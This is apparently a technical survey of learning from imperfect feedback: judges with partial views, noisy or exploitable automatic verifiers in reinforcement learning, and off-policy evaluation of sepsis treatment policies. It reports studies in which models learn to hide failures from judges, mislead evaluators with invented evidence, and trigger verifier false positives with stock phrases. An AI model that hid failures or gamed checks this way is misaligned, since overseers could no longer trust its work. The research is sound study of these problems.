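This analysis assumes that the judge's belief is fixed. If the judge knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. For example, a judge who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA would infer a failure from a silent log, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding it. Real judges may learn during training, but a reward model fitted to their earlier ratings won't reflect what they learn.

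### What ratings leave open when the beliefs are known

Suppose the learner knows exactly what the judge believes after seeing each log. With unlimited comparisons, it can then infer the return the judge expects for each log, BG, up to a constant. But different returns can produce the same BG. After a successful CUDA installation, the log is the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden a failure. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 10 to the reward for one and subtracting 10 from the reward for the other doesn't change any of the judge's ratings. A learner that settled on the wrong reward would still train the assistant to hide failures.

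Recovery is possible if every change in the rewards that alters some history's return also alters what the judge expects from at least one log. In symbols, let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each history. The condition is

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\},$$

where im Γ contains the returns that some reward function can produce, and ker B contains those that average to zero under the judge's belief for every log. Whatever lies in both is the *ambiguity*. Potential shaping leaves the best policy in the same environment unchanged, but this ambiguity can change it.

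The judge doesn't need to tell all histories apart. In the Python example, stopping after Python looks identical to succeeding silently, but this creates no ambiguity. The assistant can also try NumPy without Python, which fails visibly. Comparing that failure with a failure after Python shows what Python is worth, and therefore what stopping after it is worth. The rest of the silent log's value must come from silent successes.

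Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware training with a simulated judge in four settings of the two examples. Belief-aware training found the best policy in three settings, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck because the ratings were ambiguous. In the fourth setting, the assistant still hid failures after belief-aware training. The researchers also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns.

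### Beliefs about features

Nobody looking at a log assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe the judge's beliefs as strengths of features. Let λ(h) list how strongly each feature is really present in a history, and ε(o) how strongly the judge believes it to be present. With one weight per feature, collected in w,

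$$G(h) = w \cdot \lambda(h), \qquad \text{rating}(o) = w \cdot \varepsilon(o).$$

The learner estimates w from the ratings and the judge's beliefs, then applies it to the real features.

Suppose a judge rates pieces of code and never notices a security vulnerability. The ratings are then consistent with either a reward or a penalty for vulnerabilities. One piece of code in which the judge does notice a vulnerability is enough to tell which. If the judge rates it −2 and rates similar code that seems clean 3, the weight on vulnerabilities is −5. If the code that seemed clean also contained a vulnerability, the learner can correct its rating from 3 to −2, even though the judge never noticed.

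In general, the ratings suffice if every history's real features are a weighted sum of feature lists that the judge believes in for some observation:

$$\lambda(h) = \sum_o z_{ho}\, \varepsilon(o).$$

The judge may misread many observations, but has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time.

The learner also doesn't need the judge's exact features. It can use a substitute belief model that *covers* the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Covering means that for any weights the judge might have, some weights in the substitute give the same returns and the same ratings. Covering alone isn't enough, because a covering model is never less ambiguous than the true one and may be more so.

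Lang and Forré propose taking the substitute's features from the internal activations of a large trained model. They would train a linear function to predict the judge's ratings from the model's activations when it is given what the judge saw. They would then apply the same function to the model's activations when it is given the full history, and use the output as the reward. This could work if the judge's concepts are linear functions of the activations, for which interpretability research provides some evidence.

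The first copy also has to share the judge's blind spots. If the judge lacks only the information missing from the log, giving the model the same log may be enough. If the judge also fails to understand what the log contains, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what its activations represent. An earlier version of the model may also miss different things than people do.

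### Evaluators short of time or information

The study closest to the software examples is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors with large consequences. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read only the text of 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether an AI had really followed instructions about how to work. A majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant responses, and the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (Fleiss' κ was 0.13). The task was deliberately hard and the sample small, but the result matters because judges who don't recognise honest work create the incentive for overjustification.

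Neither study trained a model on the judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately people judged models' output before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small models (7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers. They were given the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 problems, and evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

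| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

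The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. This fits the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the models before training, because approval rose and so did the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved. The trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs.

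The programming result is a less natural demonstration than the other two because the team built evaluators' limited testing into the reward. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team based the reward on the two simplest tests in the dataset. Still, the reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

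### Would better tools remove the problem?

In Lang's examples, a log that recorded every attempt would show the judge what happened, and the perceived return would equal the true one. The programming evaluators could run the programs, which is the most direct way to check them, but they had time for only a few tests. The agent study tried a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. According to a review in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents found that the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

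An AI assistant could save the judge time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers, which raters checked for factual accuracy. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

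The team then gave new groups of about 72 raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 sentences, only search results with selected quotations clearly helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were 84–86% accurate when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when the checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong.

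Combining the checker with raters who saw the quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unassisted raters improved to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing raters the checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate in that round.

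In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who lacked expertise and knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. People who first read its arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people researched the model's long answers online, some with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, and found that the human judges had probably helped because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

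A bad assistant can still persuade people who recognise that it is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated a consistently unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for a helpful one. On the final trial, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time, significantly more than chance.

None of these experiments trained the assistant to win the judge's approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) did something similar, rewarding small models only for changing a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Assistance that adds evidence the judge can check brings the record closer to what happened. But an assistant rewarded for winning the judge's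 approval has the same incentive as the model it is supposed to help check.

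## Automatic checkers that make mistakes

When a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can check the model's final answer against it without a human judge. Another program can run the model's code against a set of tests. Programs like these, and language models that mark answers, are called *verifiers*. Training on a verifier's marks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that RLVR underlies most openly released reasoning models. The marks are easy to produce, but each carries little information, and some are wrong.

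### Learning from marks

In the usual method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then compares each answer with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

A_i is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58.

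An answer may run to thousands of words, but its mark carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which step went wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a mark carries 0.08 bits on average. When all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. That happens about 92% of the time if the model's success rate is 1%, and less than 1% of the time if it is 50%. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems that the model can sometimes solve.

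### The factor J

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or fail a right one (a *false negative*). Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers it passes and ρ₋ the share of right answers it fails, and suppose its errors are otherwise random. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ₋ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₊. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

If the verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.7. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that marks at random.

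J also scales how far the marks for right and wrong answers sit from their group's average. If a share a of the answers is right, the average mark is ρ₊ + Ja. On average, a right answer scores J(1 − a) above this and a wrong one scores Ja below it. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 1 − a and a, so the verifier's errors multiply both by J.

In January 2026, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers to a problem changes at the rate

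$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, \big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verifier's marks at random. Each result is the average of five runs.

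| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | New problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero occurred as predicted. The prediction that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones remains untested because training stopped after two passes through the data. In theory, that prediction also fails if developers add a divergence penalty. The model then settles between its starting accuracy and perfect accuracy, and it stays closer to the start when J is lower.

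At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The σ in the equation may explain why. If the model solves a problem 13% of the time, a verifier that fails 70% of right answers passes only 4% of all answers, so the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.6. A verifier that passes 70% of wrong answers passes 74% of all answers, which reduces the gap to 0.7. Rad and colleagues' formula for the end of training predicts that false positives do less damage than false negatives, but it applies only once nearly all answers are right.

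### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several kinds of verifier. The error rates for three verifiers that grade mathematics give the following values of J.

| Verifier | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Specialised reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

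An answer checker compares the final answer with a stored one. A wrong answer rarely matches by accident, but a right answer can fail because it is written as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs, because a program that passes on the few inputs tried may fail on others. The tests in one popular collection of Python problems passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also made mistakes. Tests can also be too strict. When a language model wrote replacement tests for some coding tasks, 62% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

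Language-model judges usually err by passing wrong answers, presumably because these can look plausible. Some also pass text with no content. When a handful of generic phrases and symbols were submitted in place of an answer, one judge passed them 81% of the time and another 6%. The specialised reward model in the table, however, fails far more right answers than it passes wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to pass wrong answers or fail right ones depends more on what it actually tests and who built it than on its type.

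Nearly all these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a model in training keeps changing its answers. In a test that didn't involve training, one judge that had no reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### Robust to noise, or destroyed by it?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the marks on a random 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no marks were reversed. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to zero accuracy when marks were reversed on 30% of questions. In March 2026, Zhu and Kang argued in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that claims of robustness to noisy data were invalid.

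Part of the explanation is that they studied different errors. Reversing every mark in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

so reversing 40% of groups leaves a fifth of the signal, pointing the right way. A group of eight wrong answers still teaches nothing after the reversal, because all eight then pass. If each mark instead flips independently with a 10% chance, such a group has a 57% chance of containing at least one pass, and training reinforces a wrong answer.

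Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reversing the marks of individual answers matters more than reversing those of whole groups, though Lv and colleagues thought individual reversals would hardly matter. On Python problems, reversing 10% of groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing 10% of answers individually lowered it to 0.864. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within a point of the score without reversals, though the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points. The results for individual answers come from only two runs.

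Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answer to each question with one of the model's own mistakes, so the verifier failed every right answer and passed every answer that repeated that mistake. If w is the share of wrong answers that match the key, J for that question is 1 − w − 1 = −w, which is negative every time the question comes up. The model already tends to make that mistake, and its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones.

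Earlier work reported that training on entirely wrong answer keys did almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of these keys were actually correct. With those removed, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models, accuracy was 6% to 12% lower after training on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones. The errors in this dataset were ordinary human mistakes, so the result is probably a better guide to practice than experiments with random flips.

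The two camps' results are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answer keys were wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differ, but one paper treats a loss of about this size as tolerable while the other calls it destructive.

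The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain, because J is still 0.4 with 30% of questions reversed, which should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning. If the model seldom finds a right answer, random updates may overwhelm the small signal, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The kind of error isn't the whole explanation, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found the same split between model families when the wrong answer keys were the model's most common mistakes. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost every key was wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalised poorly.

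Qwen's scores on MATH-500 are also a poor measure of what the model learned from the marks. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for using stock phrases of reasoning, without checking its answers, its accuracy peaked at 70.2%. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a related model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had seen the test problems before, while *Mirage or Method?* (2025) concludes that the pattern depends on how good the model already is at the task and that contamination alone can't explain it. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so claims about robustness may not apply to other models.

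### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model in training can exploit the errors of a verifier or a learned reward model only if those errors correlate with some feature of its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to a perfect verifier, trained models on its grades, and measured the models' true accuracy on new sums.

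| Errors built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
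| Passes anything containing a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time.

A model can learn to avoid a verifier's systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. But if the model can trigger a false positive at will, it can pass without improving. Once every answer in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, so learning stops even if half the answers are wrong.

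Whether accuracy merely stalls or collapses depends on what else comes with the trigger. The models that learned the polite word put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. The ones that learned the programming word wrote something resembling code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \text{average of } A^*_i \text{ over the answers that contain } t,$$

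where A\* is the advantage under a perfect verifier. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative C tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C usually faded away. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the programming word during training, so the same flaw did it no harm.

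The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much its mistakes will reduce final accuracy. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses both above and below the right answer. Accepting them on only one side lowered the initial error rate but made final accuracy worse, because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the programming word earned a pass only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy started to collapse and then partly recovered. At 50%, training was almost normal. This pattern is consistent with a comparison of rewards. Answers that rely on the trigger are almost never right, so at the 50% setting they pass 50% of the time, while doing the arithmetic passes up to 86% of the time once the model has learned it. If the trigger always works, doing the arithmetic can never earn a higher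 reward.

Similar collapses occur with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the same empty opening phrase, because the judge passed it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. But some systematic errors stay harmless. When one model trained for 800 steps on Python problems with leaky tests, its share of false positives didn't grow.

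### Why the marks can't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied how such errors spread. Let P be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the model's true accuracy is P(1 − q). If P rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 30 percentage points but accuracy falls from 45% to 40%. Other things being equal, a higher q also makes training push more strongly towards wrong answers, which can raise q further.

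They prove that the training record alone can't reveal these errors, just as comparing judges can't reveal a bias they all share. The verifier gives the same marks whether every passing answer is right or some are wrong, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee that fewer wrong answers pass without also losing right ones.

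The proof treats any answer that passes the verifier as possibly right or wrong. Someone who can do arithmetic would notice the invented outputs at once, but only by using knowledge about correctness that isn't in the record. The result shows that more marks from the same verifier can't replace that knowledge.

### Corrections and their tests

If the errors are random and their rates are known, developers can cancel them on average, as CleanRM does for noisy ratings. The formula for marks replaces each mark r with

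$$\frac{r - \rho_+}{J}.$$

If the checker has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.14 and for a fail to −0.29. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. The correction has to be applied after rewards are compared within the group, because dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J (1 minus the two error rates) is small. A variant needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second verifier. Zhu and Kang gave this variant the true error rates, but it still didn't help when answer keys repeated the model's own mistakes.

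*Checking the Checkers* lists what researchers tested each remedy against. Among the main ones are these.

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks for known error rates | Random and format-dependent errors, real verifiers | Gains of up to 6.7 points with real verifiers |
| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | Right answers that a rule rejects | Gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points; the small model's false positives unreported |
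| Retrain a judge on known exploits | Exploits that models found in training | No more collapses, but a new search found further exploits |
| Repair unit tests | Leaky tests for Python problems | Fixing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the false positives |

Two other methods change how training uses the marks. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) weights advantages according to an assumed error rate, and finds that rates that make training faster also make it less stable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learns only from rejections, for cases where only a fail is trustworthy. This keeps training from reinforcing false positives, but the model learns only what to avoid.

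No remedy in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models.

Occasional access to a trustworthy verifier helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step prevented most plateaus, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models mostly kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

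Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the passing answers to find out which are correct. Their correction uses the audits to steer training away from wrong answers that pass and towards right ones. It works if its effect on training is stronger than the verifier's effect in the opposite direction. In simple simulations and with one language model, it reduced the number of wrong answers that passed and raised accuracy. The audits have to continue throughout training because an early audit can miss an error that is still rare. If an error accounts for 1% of passing answers, a random audit of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

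## Judging a sepsis treatment policy from old hospital records

Hospital records show what doctors did and which patients survived. To judge a new treatment policy from them, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened under decisions that the doctors often didn't make. This is *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how well one policy would do using data collected under another. The objective is known and doesn't have to be inferred from an expert's choices, but evidence about the new policy is scarce.

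Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each a patient needs. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five levels of each treatment (none, or one of four dose ranges), for 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not.

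The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere introduced in 2018. They developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 from other American hospitals. In the test they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

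If a share m of patients die, the average reward before discounting is 100(1 − 2m), so a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, compared with the 16.4% of test patients who died in hospital. Halving sepsis deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, so the method behind the estimate deserves a close look.

### Reweighting past patients

They used a form of *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Under any policy π, the probability of a patient's whole history h is

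$$P_\pi(h) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Let π_b be the doctors' policy and π_e the policy under evaluation. The terms that describe how patients respond to treatment are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$w(h) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(h)}{P_{\pi_b}(h)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Nobody needs a model of the disease to calculate this weight. Multiplying each patient's total reward R by it and averaging over the doctors' patients gives the value of the new policy:

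$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w R] = \sum_h P_{\pi_b}(h)\, \frac{P_{\pi_e}(h)}{P_{\pi_b}(h)}\, R(h) = \sum_h P_{\pi_e}(h)\, R(h) = V(\pi_e).$$

For example, if doctors give a drug to a quarter of the patients in some state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who received it counts four times.

The derivation requires that doctors sometimes take each action the new policy might take, and that the recorded state include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But a doctor at the bedside sees things that never reach the database. If those things affect both the treatment and survival, the weights are wrong, and more records of the same kind won't correct them.

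Even when both conditions hold, long histories use up the data. Suppose the new policy always recommends a single action, and doctors agree with it 70% of the time at each step. One disagreement makes a patient's weight zero. After 13 steps, the average stay in Gottesman's data, the share of patients who still count is

$$0.7^{13} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about 1%. Each of them carries a weight of about 103. Among patients who stay for only four steps, 24% still count, so the patients who remain are mostly those with short stays.

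The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry as much information as the weighted data in hand:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one patient has a weight of 99 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4.

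The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of zero by softening the policy, so that it chose its preferred action 99% of the time and divided the remaining 1% among the other 24. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a single disagreement between doctor and policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose the policy's preferred action or the one they took.

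### Estimators and their costs

Basic importance sampling is right on average, but a single estimate can exceed the highest possible value. Suppose 1,000 patients each stay for 13 steps, with a 70% chance at each step that their treatment matches the new policy. About 10 patients should match at every step, and each gets a weight of about 103. If 15 match and all survive, the estimate is 15 × 103 × 100/1,000, or about 155, although the highest possible value is 100.

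*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate is an average of rewards that patients received, so it can't fall outside the range of possible rewards. But it is biased when few patients count toward it. If only one patient's treatment matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome. The AI Clinician's developers used this estimator, and it is still common. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes its use on 6,928 patients, with a reward that combines survival with changes in an organ failure score.

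*Fitted-Q evaluation* does without these weights. It trains a model Q̂ to predict the value of each action in each state, assuming that the new policy makes all later decisions:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q(s', a').$$

The model is fitted to every step of every patient's stay, so its estimates vary much less. But when the new policy chooses something doctors seldom do, the model has to extrapolate from other patients and other treatments, and the records can't be used to check whether the extrapolation is correct.

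*Doubly robust* estimators start from such a model and use the weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, the estimate for one patient is

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\,\big(R - \hat Q(s,a)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s)\, \hat Q(s,a').$$

Suppose survival scores 100 and the new policy always gives a drug that doctors give to a quarter of patients. Everyone who receives it survives, but the model predicts a value of only 60. A patient who received the drug contributes 60 + 4 × (100 − 60) = 220, and the others contribute 60 each. The average over four patients is 100, the correct value. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. Over a long stay, however, the corrections involve the same enormous products as before. When almost no patient has a useful weight,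 the estimate is corrected very little and keeps the model's errors.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from 80% of their patients, estimated its value on the other 20%, and repeated this for 50 random splits. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set had a weight above zero, and those patients had stayed for 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. The team calls the number of patients with nonzero weights the effective sample size. The formula above cannot give a larger number, since the nonzero weights are unequal.

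The team then evaluated a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state. This is as close to ordinary practice as a deterministic policy can be, but only 167 patients counted toward the estimate. At the 21% mortality in these records, the standard error of the estimated mortality is about 8 percentage points with 25 equally weighted patients and about 3 with 167. A policy that saved one patient in fifty would be a major advance, but that 2-point drop in mortality would be too small to detect with either sample.

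The estimators also disagreed. Unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, which looks optimistic because, with this study's heavier discounting, a 13-step stay without any deaths would be worth only 51. A weighted doubly robust estimator, which is subject to some of the same optimism, suggested that the learned policy beat the doctors. A weighted estimator with no model showed no such advantage and ranked never treating anyone as the best policy.

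Patients who receive no fluids or vasopressors during their stay are seldom very ill, which biases the estimate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis. Doctors treat half of these, and 5% die with or without treatment. The other 100 are severely ill, doctors treat all of them, and 40% die. Overall mortality is 8.5%. To evaluate a policy of no treatment, the estimator uses only the 450 untreated mild patients, gives each a weight of 2, and produces a mortality estimate of 5%. If 80% of the severely ill would die without treatment, the true mortality under this policy is 12.5%.

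The calculation leaves out the severely ill because none of them went untreated. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this omission. That sum is 900 here but should be about 1,000, so checking the weights would have revealed a problem. This is one reason Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining how the weights are distributed.

The same gap in the records can mislead the learning algorithm. The team's learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly tried on them, looked better than aggressive treatment.

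The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. The team sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and used the group as the state. Repeating this with different random starting points gave policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, they agreed on 14%. Two policies that disagree this often can't both be close to the best one, and an effective sample of 25 is too small to show which, if either, is.

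### Mortality plots that flatter any policy

Some researchers avoid weights and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The AI Clinician's developers used both this method and importance sampling. Their plots were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses matched, which seems to show that following the recommendations saves lives.

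Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for their own policy. They then plotted the curve for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and both had the same U shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

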